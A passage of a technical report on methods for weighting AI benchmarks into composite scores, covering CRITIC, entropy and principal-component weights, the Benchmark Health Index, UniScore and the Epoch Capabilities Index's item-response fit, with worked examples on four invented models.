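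A negative weight means that a model's composite goes up when its safety score goes down. That accurately describes these four models, since the more capable ones did worse on safety, but it is absurd as a scoring rule. Some analysts use the squared weights instead, which are positive and already add up to 1. S would then get a weight of 0.21, and a higher safety score would raise the composite, but the size of the weight would still depend on how negatively S correlates with the other scores.

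### CRITIC

CRITIC turns the preference for agreement around. Diakoulaki and colleagues introduced it in 1995 for decisions with several criteria, and the name stands for "criteria importance through intercriteria correlation". A benchmark gets more weight if its scores spread widely and if they don't follow the other benchmarks' scores. With r_bk as the correlation between benchmarks b and k,

C_b = σ_b × Σ (1 − r_bk)

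w_b = C_b / (sum of all the C)

The sum measures how much a benchmark conflicts with the others. Each other benchmark adds 0 to the sum if the two are perfectly positively correlated, 1 if they are uncorrelated, and 2 if they are perfectly negatively correlated.

K and M correlate perfectly, because both rise in equal steps from A to D, and each correlates with G at 0.99. Both correlate with S at −0.80, which accounts for almost all their conflict. K and M each have a total conflict of 0 + 0.01 + 1.80 = 1.81, and G has about the same. S conflicts with all three, so its total is 1.80 + 1.80 + 1.79 = 5.39, out of a possible 6.

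Multiplying by the standard deviations gives C values of 0.020 for K, 0.304 for M, 0.307 for G and 0.603 for S. The weights are therefore about 0.02, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.49. Model C now leads with 0.642, and model D falls to 0.606. Even model A, the weakest on every test but safety, moves ahead of model B.

Textbook CRITIC first rescales each row to run from 0 to 1. K's rescaled scores are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, the same as M's, so both have a standard deviation of 0.373. K's weight rises tenfold to 0.17, equal to M's and G's, while S gets 0.50. Because rescaling removes most of the differences in spread, the weights depend almost entirely on the conflict term. The same rescaling affects standard-deviation weights even more, making them nearly equal at about 0.25 for each of the four benchmarks.

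The table shows the results. Each composite applies its weights to the raw scores, except the principal component, which needs standardised scores.

| Rule | K | M | G | S | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | D, 0.708 to C's 0.693 |
| Proportional to discriminability | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.20 | D, 0.659 to C's 0.600 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.24 | D, 0.657 to C's 0.614 |
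| Entropy | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 | D, 0.671 to C's 0.584 |
| Inverse error variance, equal test lengths | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | D, 0.776 to C's 0.764 |
| Peer agreement, negatives set to zero | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | D, 0.777 to C's 0.690 |
| First principal component | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.46 | D, 2.60 to C's 0.56 |
| CRITIC on raw scores | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 | C, 0.642 to D's 0.606 |
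| CRITIC on rescaled scores | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 | C, 0.695 to D's 0.639 |

Peer agreement and CRITIC use much the same information about S, but peer agreement treats disagreement as a sign of a bad test, while CRITIC treats it as a sign of new information. Whoever picks the formula chooses between these interpretations before any scores come in.

### The Benchmark Health Index

In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the fullest recent pipeline for scoring benchmarks automatically. They collected 416 candidate benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. After dropping those with scores from fewer than three models and aligning the rest, they kept 158. They score each benchmark on discrimination, resistance to saturation and impact, and use CRITIC to weight the three scores.

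Discrimination combines two statistics:

pair share = share of model pairs further apart than 2% of the benchmark's score range

spread = (90th percentile − 10th percentile) / 100

Scores here run from 0 to 100. Zhu and colleagues rescale both statistics across all the benchmarks and combine them with standard-deviation weights.

The pair share's threshold shrinks with the range. On the invented quiz K, the range is 0.03, so any gap above 0.0006 counts and all six pairs pass. Only one passed under the fixed threshold of 0.02 that Qian and colleagues use. Among the real benchmarks, HumanEval, an old test of writing short programs, has a perfect pair share of 1.00, based on just four models. Its discrimination score of 0.55 is higher than MMLU-Pro's 0.46, although MMLU-Pro has results for 47 models and a slightly wider spread.

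Zhu and colleagues call the spread statistic a "robust coefficient of variation", but it doesn't divide by the mean, so it avoids discriminability's bias towards hard tests. On the invented suite, M and G both have a spread of 0.36, although G's average score is lower.

**Estimating the models.** The other two scores need an estimate of how capable each model is. To rate a benchmark, Zhu and colleagues leave that benchmark out and compute each model's win rate W against the other models on all the remaining ones, with ties as half a win. They then reduce the estimate for models with few results:

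θ = W × [log(1 + n) / log(1 + N)]^(1/4)

Here N is the number of remaining benchmarks, and n is the number of those on which the model has a score. A model with scores on 10 of 157 benchmarks keeps 83% of its win rate, so the reduction is mild.

Leaving out the benchmark under review prevents direct circularity, where a benchmark's results help determine which models count as strong and the benchmark is then scored on how well it separates them. It can't remove errors that the remaining benchmarks share.

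**Resistance to saturation.** The static part is the average headroom, with capable models counting for more:

static = 1 − Σ(score × θ) / Σθ

In the invented suite, leaving out S gives models A, B, C and D win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. S then has a static score of 0.42, higher than its plain average headroom of 0.35, because the strongest model is also the least safe. The static scores for K, M and G are 0.08, 0.43 and 0.50.

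A dynamic part fits a straight line to the scores over time and projects the benchmark's average 30 days ahead:

dynamic = 1 − (average score + 30 × daily increase)

with a floor of zero. If the trend points downwards, the static value replaces it. The final figure is 80% static and 20% dynamic.

The dynamic score is higher than the static one in eight of the ten benchmarks for which the paper prints the components, although one would expect the projection to show less headroom than there is now. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the static score is 0.62 and the dynamic score 0.67. The dynamic score is probably higher because the projection starts from the plain average of all models, while the static score gives more weight to the best ones. The 20% share therefore works more as a small correction towards the weaker models than as a forecast.

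For tests without a maximum score, Zhu and colleagues divide each score by 1.25 times the best score observed so far, which puts the current leader at 80 out of 100. Such a test always has at least 20 points of headroom, however good models get, so it can never look fully saturated. The overall ranking hardly changed when they tried factors from 1.10 to 1.50, but only six of the benchmarks lack a maximum score.

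**Impact.** This is the share of all estimated capability that belongs to models with a reported score on the benchmark:

impact = √(Σθ of the models that report it / Σθ of all models)

The square root reduces the advantage of very popular tests. Humanity's Last Exam has scores from 56 models and an impact of 0.77. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has scores from 61 models but a lower impact of 0.72, because the models with scores on Humanity's Last Exam are generally stronger.

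On this data, CRITIC's elaborate procedure for setting objective weights gives its three components about equal weight. Discrimination gets 32.63%, resistance to saturation 35.74% and impact 31.63%. The first version of the index, which covered 106 benchmarks, had similar weights of 32.98%, 35.74% and 31.28%. Humanity's Last Exam, which ranks first, scores 0.685 with the formula and 0.687 with a plain average. Across the ten benchmarks with printed components, switching to a plain average never changes the index by more than 0.015. The only change in their order is that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, swap places.

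### How well the index holds up

Zhu and colleagues tested the first version by removing one of the three scores at a time. They compared the resulting order with the full ranking by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same:

| Score removed | Correlation with the full ranking | Largest move, in places out of 106 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.88 | 57 |
| Resistance to saturation | 0.88 | 58 |
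| Impact | 0.93 | 41 |

Each score therefore affects the result. The three correlated with one another at less than 0.30, so they measure different properties. Neither finding shows whether these are the right properties, because adding a column of random numbers would also move benchmarks a long way, and it would correlate with nothing.

The stability tests mostly change one constant and rerun the whole pipeline. Varying the 2% threshold between 0.5% and 5% produced rankings that had a correlation of at least 0.958 with the default ranking, and varying the projection window or the 80:20 split changed almost nothing. The weights were less stable than the rankings. In the first version, moving the threshold from 0.5% to 5% raised the weight of discrimination from 28% to 39%. This is probably a problem for anyone who wants to reuse the weights and not only the order of the benchmarks.

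To test the effect of random error, Zhu and colleagues added noise to the scores and compared CRITIC with equal weights. CRITIC stayed closer to the original ranking at all six noise levels, but only by small margins, with correlations of 0.858 against 0.843 at the highest level. When they removed models at random, equal weights did slightly better at nine of the 12 levels. CRITIC preserved more of the top ten than equal weights did when up to a quarter of the models were removed, but less when more were removed. These results give little reason to prefer CRITIC to a plain average, as expected when its weights are all so close to a third.

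The first version defended CRITIC with an experiment that removed some of the models and measured how much the results varied from run to run. CRITIC's results varied less than those of equal weights when 15% of the models were removed, which the paper treated as superior stability, but more when 55% were removed, which it treated as an accurate reflection of growing uncertainty. The experiment can't provide much evidence for CRITIC if both outcomes count in its favour.

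Zhu and colleagues also report that the index separates saturated benchmarks from those at the frontier. For example, Humanity's Last Exam ranks 1st and ZeroBench, a very hard test of reasoning about images, ranks 7th, while HumanEval ranks 113th and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranks 140th. But resistance to saturation makes up more than a third of the index, so some separation follows from the formula. An independent check would need a judgement of saturation that didn't use the same scores.

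The separation is much weaker in the middle of the ranking. AIME 2025 has a resistance score of 0.12, lower than HumanEval's 0.17, but ranks 16th because many strong models have reported scores on it and it discriminates well across the whole field. The telecommunications part of Tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has a resistance score of 0.11 and ranks 20th. Both could be useful for comparing weaker models, but a developer who picked the top 20 as a suite for frontier models would get at least two tests with very little room for scores to improve.

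The index may also favor popular benchmarks. The number of models with a reported score on a benchmark correlates at 0.91 with its impact and at 0.47 with its final index, but hardly at all with its resistance to saturation. New benchmarks do not seem to be at a disadvantage for long, since 37% of those less than a year old are in the top quarter of the ranking, compared with 22% of older ones. Among benchmarks released in the last six months, however, scores clearly rise with age, which suggests that a new benchmark scores lower until developers adopt it.

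The data limit this method. Developers ran most of these evaluations themselves and chose which results to publish, often without describing the settings. Zhu and colleagues merged different monthly editions of LiveCodeBench, a coding test, assuming they were equally difficult. They also measured discrimination using scores achieved without tools and saturation using scores achieved with tools, which is defensible but means that two parts of the index can describe different tests under one name.

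### From rating benchmarks to weighting models

The Benchmark Health Index rates benchmarks, not models. Its weights of 32.63%, 35.74% and 31.63% apply to discrimination, resistance to saturation and impact, not to individual benchmarks. The simplest way to turn its ratings into benchmark weights for a model's composite score is again to divide each rating by the total of all the ratings.

If the ten benchmarks with printed components formed a suite, Humanity's Last Exam would get a weight of 0.145 and GSM8K 0.047. GSM8K would then have about a third of the influence of the top-rated test, even though the paper describes GSM8K as saturated. Squaring the ratings first would reduce that to about a tenth. Both methods keep the benchmarks in the same order, and the index gives no basis for choosing between them. Giving equal weights to every benchmark above a cut-off might also be reasonable.

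*The Measure of All Measures* scores both benchmarks and models within one framework. It defines hardness, separability and diversity as measures of benchmark quality, then derives a leaderboard index that rewards a model for solving difficult questions. The framework covers suites for mathematics, coding, knowledge, instruction following and agentic work.

A very simple version of the idea makes each benchmark's weight proportional to its average failure rate, which in the invented suite is 0.085 for K, 0.475 for M, 0.55 for G and 0.35 for S. The weights are then 0.06, 0.33, 0.38 and 0.24, close to the standard-deviation weights, and D leads by 0.663 to 0.624. In a real suite, a benchmark can easily be hard without spreading the models' scores. A test that every model fails would get the largest weight under this rule but would not distinguish between the models, and one with a wrong answer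 key would look very hard.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that plain accuracy already weights each difficulty level by the number of questions at that level. A test with 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones gives easy material 80% of the score, even if nobody intended that. The paper estimates each question's difficulty and compares the distribution with a target using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of the distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the target. It also reports the largest gap between neighbouring difficulties, because a model could improve a lot within that gap without its score changing. The method shows how a test weights difficulty, but someone still has to choose the target.

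Other researchers have tried to keep individual tests useful. Etzine and colleagues (2025) proposed a weighted metric for saturated benchmarks, which Zhu and colleagues list as one way to do this. To illustrate the general approach, suppose K has 100 questions, of which all four models solve 90 and none solves seven. D solves the other three, C two of them, B one and A none. Giving all the weight to these three questions turns scores of 0.90 to 0.93 into scores of 0 to 1. Reweighting makes existing differences easier to see but no more certain, and in this example one lucky guess would move a model's score by a third of the scale.

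### Weights from an outside signal

All the rules so far use only the benchmarks' own scores, perhaps with an estimate of their error. *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) presents UniScore, a system for judging texts that also uses an outside measure of quality. UniScore weights criteria such as expertise or length rather than benchmarks, but the same steps would work on a score matrix.

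For Amazon product reviews, Bang and colleagues used the number of "helpful" votes as the outside signal. They put the reviews with the most votes in one group and those with the fewest in another. A small language model rated the reviews in both groups from 1 to 5 on criteria such as expertise, but for length they converted a word count to the same scale. For each criterion, they then computed the Jensen–Shannon distance d between the two groups' ratings, which is 0 if the ratings have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

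The distances become weights through the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method in which experts normally state how many times more important one criterion is than another. Bang and colleagues fill in those comparisons by formula:

importance of i relative to j = 1 + 8 × (d_i − d_j), if d_i is at least d_j

The reverse comparison is 1 divided by that number, so the ratios run from 1/9 to 9. The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, the set of weights that best fits all the pairwise ratios by the method's own measure of fit. Each criterion then gets a plus sign if the better group scored higher on it and a minus sign if that group scored lower.

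Suppose users prefer the invented models C and D to A and B. On K, M and G the two pairs don't overlap, so each distance is 1. On S, with the scores sorted into three equal bins, the distance is 0.71. The formula gives each of the other tests 3.3 times the importance of S, and the signed weights are 0.30 for K, M and G and −0.09 for S. K counts as much as M because the distance depends only on the overlap, not on the size of the gap. If the outside signal were a safety record on which A and C did best, the weight for S would be positive and the others negative. The choice of signal thus determines what the composite rewards, and this value judgement is at least visible.

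On the Amazon reviews, UniScore gave length a weight of 0.47, specificity 0.18 and expertise 0.17, with small negative weights for clear sentiment (−0.11) and consistency (−0.07). Linear regression on the same criteria gave length a weight of 0.79 and gave expertise and specificity slightly negative weights. Bang and colleagues consider their own weights more plausible. They may be right, but matching expectations is a weak test of weights that are meant to come from data.

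They also claim that UniScore beats every baseline on every dataset and metric, but their results don't support this. UniScore ranked the Amazon reviews best, with a Spearman correlation of up to 0.430 with the votes, compared with 0.408 for a neural network and 0.376 for regression. But regression had a higher ordinary correlation than UniScore, 0.215 to 0.194. The neural network was slightly better at ranking a set of news summaries. In detecting signs of depression in tweets, UniScore had the best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, but it was less accurate than regression, the neural network and a random forest.

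## Weights implied by a statistical model of capability

CRITIC and similar rules compute weights first and then combine the scores. Item response theory, the method from educational testing behind Epoch's index, does both at once. It treats capability as latent, meaning an unobserved quantity inferred from test results. The model has no explicit test weights, but its estimate depends more on some tests than on others, so the implied weights can be calculated.

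Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, give the usual formula for a single question:

chance of a correct answer = logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope measures how sharply the question separates test-takers whose ability is close to its difficulty. A simpler version of the theory sets every slope to 1, so every question counts the same.

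### How Epoch fits its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks:

performance = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

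Real scores scatter around the curve, and Epoch gives each benchmark its own noise parameter for this. With p as the expected score,

standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(p(1 − p))

A noise parameter of 0.1 means that scores typically differ from the curve by 0.10 where the expected score is 0.5, and by 0.06 where it is 0.9. The parameter reflects luck, differences in how people ran the test, and any unusual strength or weakness a model has in that kind of task.

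The fit is Bayesian. It starts with a wide range of possible values for each capability, difficulty, slope and noise parameter, and narrows each range to the values that make the observed scores plausible. Each model's published ECI is the average of its remaining range, with a 90% interval around it. Slopes and noise start from ranges that all the benchmarks share, so a new benchmark with only a few scores gets fairly typical values, and its weight depends largely on the other benchmarks until more results arrive.

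Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores outside that range provide little information about the model's level. Of the four invented models, only A could qualify, and only if its quiz score of exactly 0.90 counts as within the range. B, C and D all score above 0.9 on the quiz, so each has only three usable scores.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scores of two models as anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to them. The anchors don't affect how much one benchmark counts relative to another.

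### What changed since the December 2025 paper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used the same curve but fitted it by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error, with a small added penalty on large parameter values. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 came out at 2.65. A model needed only four benchmark scores to be included, even if they were close to 0 or 1. The public index introduced the anchors of 130 and 150, before the change of method.

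Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a page about the statistician who leads work on the index, dates the announcement of the Bayesian version to 4 November 2026. The stated reasons for this version are better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly.

The change also affects the weights. Ordinary least squares counts a five-point error equally on every benchmark and at every score level. The Bayesian fit estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes smaller errors near 0 and 1, so a five-point error counts for more on a less noisy benchmark or near either limit.

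### How much a benchmark reveals about a model

Epoch AI does not publish weights for its benchmarks. Its *FAQ* says only that the index gives more weight to the benchmarks with the most signal. The derivation below is this report's approximation, based on Epoch's formulas. It treats every benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise as known, and uses only the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

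If a model's capability rises by one point, its expected score rises by slope × p(1 − p). Statisticians measure how much a score reveals about capability by squaring that rise and dividing by the variance of the score, which here is 4 × noise² × p(1 − p). The result is called Fisher information:

information ≈ slope² × p(1 − p) / (4 × noise²)

The total information from independent tests is the sum of the information from each, and the variance of the capability estimate is roughly 1 divided by that total. A benchmark's share of the total information is therefore a reasonable measure of its weight in the estimate.

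In Krumdick and colleagues' formula, a single right-or-wrong question provides slope² × p(1 − p) of information, where p is the probability of a correct answer. A benchmark therefore provides as much information as 1 / (4 × noise²) independent questions with the same slope. With a noise of 0.1, the centre of Epoch's starting range for typical noise, that is 25 questions, even if the benchmark contains thousands.

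If ARC-AGI and WeirdML had equal noise, their information would compare as follows:

| Capability | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML | ARC-AGI's information, as a multiple of WeirdML's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 6.9 |
| 155 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 3.3 |
| 165 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The weight of a benchmark therefore depends on the model being measured. ARC-AGI carries about seven times as much information as WeirdML about a model with a capability score of 145, but less than WeirdML about a model at 165. They are equally informative at about 163, close to the scores of today's best models. In September 2026, before the change of method, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

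This comparison assumes equal noise, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If ARC-AGI were twice as noisy as WeirdML, its advantage at 145 would fall from 6.9 to 1.7.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same effect in terms of an error bar that widens as a test saturates. In its calculation, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, puts a model at 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% puts it at 176 ± 4. The post also explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of models very precisely, and that varying their difficulty widens the range but reduces the precision.

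But near the ceiling, the answer depends heavily on the assumed noise. The post assumes the same noise at every score level and warns that this fits poorly at the extremes. Under that assumption, ARC-AGI would carry only 8% of WeirdML's information at a capability of 165, compared with 76% under Epoch's standard deviation. Epoch's actual fit uses a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and its exact shape matters too. If both tests have a noise of 0.03, the full distribution gives 85%, close to the approximation. With a noise of 0.1, it gives ARC-AGI about twice WeirdML's information, because it treats the difference between 0.98 and 0.999 as meaningful. Epoch limits this effect by capping scores at 0.999. So the factor of seven in the middle of the range is fairly solid, given equal noise, but it is much less certain which test counts more at the frontier.

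### How far one extra point moves the estimate

A developer who wanted a higher index would ask a different question, namely how far the estimate rises for each extra point on a given benchmark. With the same approximation, the estimated capability is the value at which these terms add up to zero over all the benchmarks:

(slope / noise²) × (actual score − expected score)

Raising one actual score by a small amount therefore moves the estimate by

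shift ≈ gain × (slope / noise²) / Σ [slope² × p(1 − p) / noise²]

The sum in the denominator runs over all the model's benchmarks, so it is the same whichever score goes up, and the benchmarks' weights differ only through slope / noise². At equal noise, a point on ARC-AGI counts as much as 0.21 / 0.08 = 2.6 points on WeirdML, whatever the model's capability.

If every model has taken every benchmark, the index therefore ranks the models in nearly the same order as a plain weighted sum with weights proportional to slope / noise². Difficulty doesn't appear in those weights, so Epoch's phrase "difficulty-based task weighting" is a little misleading. Difficulty matters when models have taken different benchmarks, because a score of 50% on a hard benchmark implies a higher capability than 50% on an easy one. An extra point on the hard benchmark doesn't necessarily count for more, though.

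The size of the shift depends on how much other information there is. Suppose ARC-AGI and WeirdML were a model's only two tests, again with equal noise:

| Capability | Shift from one extra point on ARC-AGI | Shift from one extra point on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 0.17 ECI points | 0.06 ECI points |
| 165 | 1.30 ECI points | 0.50 ECI points |

Each raw point moves the stronger model's estimate nearly eight times as far as the weaker model's, because both tests are less informative about the stronger model. With dozens of benchmarks the shifts would be much smaller, but they would still grow as the suite saturated. This is awkward because the developers of the strongest models probably benefit most from a high rank.

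The total a developer can gain also depends on how much room is left for improvement. At 165, the expected score is 1.6 points below the maximum on ARC-AGI and 17 points below it on WeirdML. A developer could therefore gain about four times as much in total from WeirdML, even though each point there adds less.

The 2025 method created a different incentive because it used least squares, under which influence is proportional to slope × p(1 − p) and so shrinks near the ceiling. With the same two slopes, a point on WeirdML would have been worth 3.4 points on ARC-AGI at a capability of 165. Under the Bayesian fit, the ARC-AGI point is worth more if the noise is equal. The reversal may be even stronger for a model that does unexpectedly well, because the beta distribution works with log odds, which rise steeply near 1. If a model's other results predict 0.90 on a test, going from 0.98 to 0.99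 pushes its capability estimate up about six times as hard as the approximation implies.

In practice, a changed score also shifts the benchmark's estimated difficulty, slope and noise, because Epoch fits all the parameters together. This makes little difference when a benchmark has results for many models, but could matter a lot when it has only a few.

### The invented suite

If the four invented models A, B, C and D are one unit apart on a capability scale, in that order, fitting the curve gives slopes of about 0.13 for the knowledge quiz K, 0.64 for the mathematics test M and 0.66 for the coding task G. The safety test S would need a slope of −0.37 because its scores mostly fall as capability rises.

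Epoch's fit only allows positive slopes, so it fits S with an almost flat curve and a noise of about 0.12 to account for the scatter. S then has practically no influence, because the method assumes that every benchmark measures the same capability. Peer agreement with negative values set to zero had the same effect.

At equal noise, the weights on raw scores are 0.09 for K, 0.45 for M and 0.46 for G, and D leads C by 0.720 to 0.606. The weights change quickly if the noise differs. If K were four times as precise as the other two, its weight relative to theirs would rise 16-fold, giving it 61% of the total, although the models differ on it by only three points. That would be justified if those three points reflected capability, but if they reflected something like familiarity with the quiz's format, the index would mostly measure that familiarity.

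The share of information each test supplies again varies by model. For A, the weakest model, M supplies about 55% and G about 44%. For D, M supplies about 44% and G about 56%, because G is the harder test and so gives more information about strong models.

### One capability or several

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that no single number can describe what a model can do, but argues that one number predicts benchmark scores well enough to be useful. Its curves explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

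The errors followed a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined this pattern with a principal component analysis, in which the first component was close to the index. The second, which Epoch named after Claude, distinguished models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

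Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index. The second figure is high partly because the benchmarks are inputs to the index. The first is also somewhat inflated, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that this makes benchmarks with sparse results over a long period look more alike than they are. Even if scores across several years of models share a strong common factor, the current leading models could have very different strengths and weaknesses.

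Those differences show up among the top models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index in September, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on Epoch's index for software engineering. Epoch's practical answer to the objection is to publish separate indexes for software and mathematics, which works well for anyone who knows which field they care about.

A more ambitious approach gives each model several abilities and lets each benchmark draw on them in different proportions. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses four: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks, and answering older question sets. It also includes groups of humans as test-takers. It predicted left-out scores far better than a one-dimensional version did. The humans may account for a good part of that gain, because they find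 many abstract puzzles easy and specialist science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. One dimension can't fit both patterns, but it might still do well enough for models alone.

The available data are too sparse to determine the four abilities without further assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, or about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the fit found different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on one set only under the assumptions that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on agentic tasks, though the results for the leading models stayed the same.

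Krumdick and colleagues had much denser data, with answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks. Their version has one general ability and three narrower ones:

chance of a correct answer = logistic(slope × (general ability + weighted sum of narrower abilities − difficulty))

They tested it by predicting how models it had not seen would score on 112 tasks that those models had not taken. The average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 well-chosen questions and below 6 after 128. The multidimensional version predicted more accurately than the one-dimensional one overall, but when the method had to pick all the questions in advance, the two were about equal until they reached 32 questions. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The result may therefore not carry over fully to the current frontier, although a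 preliminary check suggested that it would.

Researchers also disagree about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in language models' results, while Ilić (2023) found only one. The weights depend on this number. In a statistical model with one ability, the invented safety test is noise and gets almost no weight, but in a model with two, it could become the main measure of the second ability.

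A statistical model that estimates several abilities does not by itself produce a composite score. The information a benchmark provides is then a table with a row and a column for each ability, so a benchmark can be very informative about coding but useless for science. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to choose how much coding and science should count, because the statistical fit cannot determine those weights.

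### The shape of the curve

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the steady rise of Epoch's index and the exponential growth of time horizons, the length of the tasks that models can complete, are essentially the same trend plotted on different axes, and that neither really measures capability. Epoch's *FAQ* says that in theory a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the index's scale, but that depends on the choice of a logistic curve.

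This objection matters less for weighting, because stretching part of the capability scale, and all the curves with it, would change the information from every benchmark by the same factor at any given level. The benchmarks' relative weights would stay the same. The assumption that every benchmark follows the same kind of curve is riskier.

The curve assumes that a capable enough model will score close to 100%, so faulty questions can lead it to underestimate a model's capability. If errors in the answer key limited every score on ARC-AGI to 0.95, even a perfect model would be rated 159 based on that test alone. New, very hard benchmarks can cause the opposite error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that their difficulty is probably overestimated, since most models so far have scored near the bottom of the curve. The first model to do well on such a test might then be rated too highly.

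In the 2025 fit, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubled its total weight, although the questions were the same. The noise parameters should reduce this effect, because shorter tests have more random error, but they can't remove it. Both halves would share any error from the test's format or from a model's talent for that kind of task, and the fit would treat that shared error as independent in each half.

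### Missing and selected scores

Under Epoch's method, a model gains nothing merely by skipping the hard tests, because the fit accounts for how easy the remaining tests are. It can still gain by skipping tests on which it does worse than its general level of capability would predict.

Suppose a developer runs eight equally informative benchmarks, and an estimate of the model's capability from any one of them would be off by about 4 points. If the developer publishes only the four most favorable results, the combined estimate will be about 2.9 points too high on average. That is more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and about ten weeks of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier since September 2024. The published interval would not reflect this error, because it is based only on the scores used in the fit.

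Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report their best results, so it runs some benchmarks itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering results too. This helps most with the models that Epoch tests most. In comments on Epoch AI's launch post, its staff say that they prioritise frontier models, so coverage of smaller ones is less complete. Requiring four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 ensures some useful evidence about each model, but a developer could also choose which four to report.

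According to *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch's own procedure also selects among scores, taking a model's best on each benchmark even if the scores come from different settings for how long the model thinks. A model tested at many settings has more chances of a lucky high score than one tested once. The four-ability version avoids this by treating each setting as a separate model, but that leaves even fewer scores for each.

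### Scores that rise without capability

Epoch AI also says that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate their models. Its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* calls the extreme case "benchmaxxing", where a developer prioritises high scores even though its models lag in the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

The fit offers some protection if the inflation is uneven. If many developers train for one benchmark to different degrees, its scores will scatter more widely around the curve, its noise parameter will rise and its influence will fall. If only one developer trains for it, the noise parameter changes little, so the inflated score keeps almost its full influence. And if a developer raises all of its scores to the levels expected of a more capable model, the inflation is indistinguishable from real progress, because the fit uses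 only the scores.

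## Whether the derived weights are valid

In a weighted sum, the weights set rates of exchange between benchmarks. A surplus on one benchmark can make up for a deficit on another, and the ratio of their weights determines how large the surplus must be. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes of national performance, makes this point about averages in general. Most people instead read a weight as a statement of importance, so that a benchmark with 40% matters twice as much as one with 20%.

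With equal weights in the invented suite, a model can lose 10 points on the safety test S and keep the same composite score by gaining 10 points on the coding task G. Entropy weighting gave G a weight of 0.54 and S a weight of 0.10, so one extra point on coding makes up for more than five lost points on safety. Under CRITIC on raw scores, it takes about two points on coding to make up for one on safety. Nobody chose the last two rates, which follow from how the four models' scores happen to spread and correlate. A sensible first check on any set of weights is whether the composite's users would accept the trade-offs it implies.

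### Effective weights

Rates of exchange don't show which benchmarks are responsible for the current ranking. For that, psychologists in the 1960s introduced the effective weight, which Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, define by the covariance between a benchmark's weighted score and the composite:

effective weight of b = w_b × covariance(score on b, composite) / variance(composite)

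Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The effective weights always add up to 1, but they can be very different from the nominal weights:

| Benchmark | Equal nominal weight | Effective weight | CRITIC nominal weight | Effective weight |
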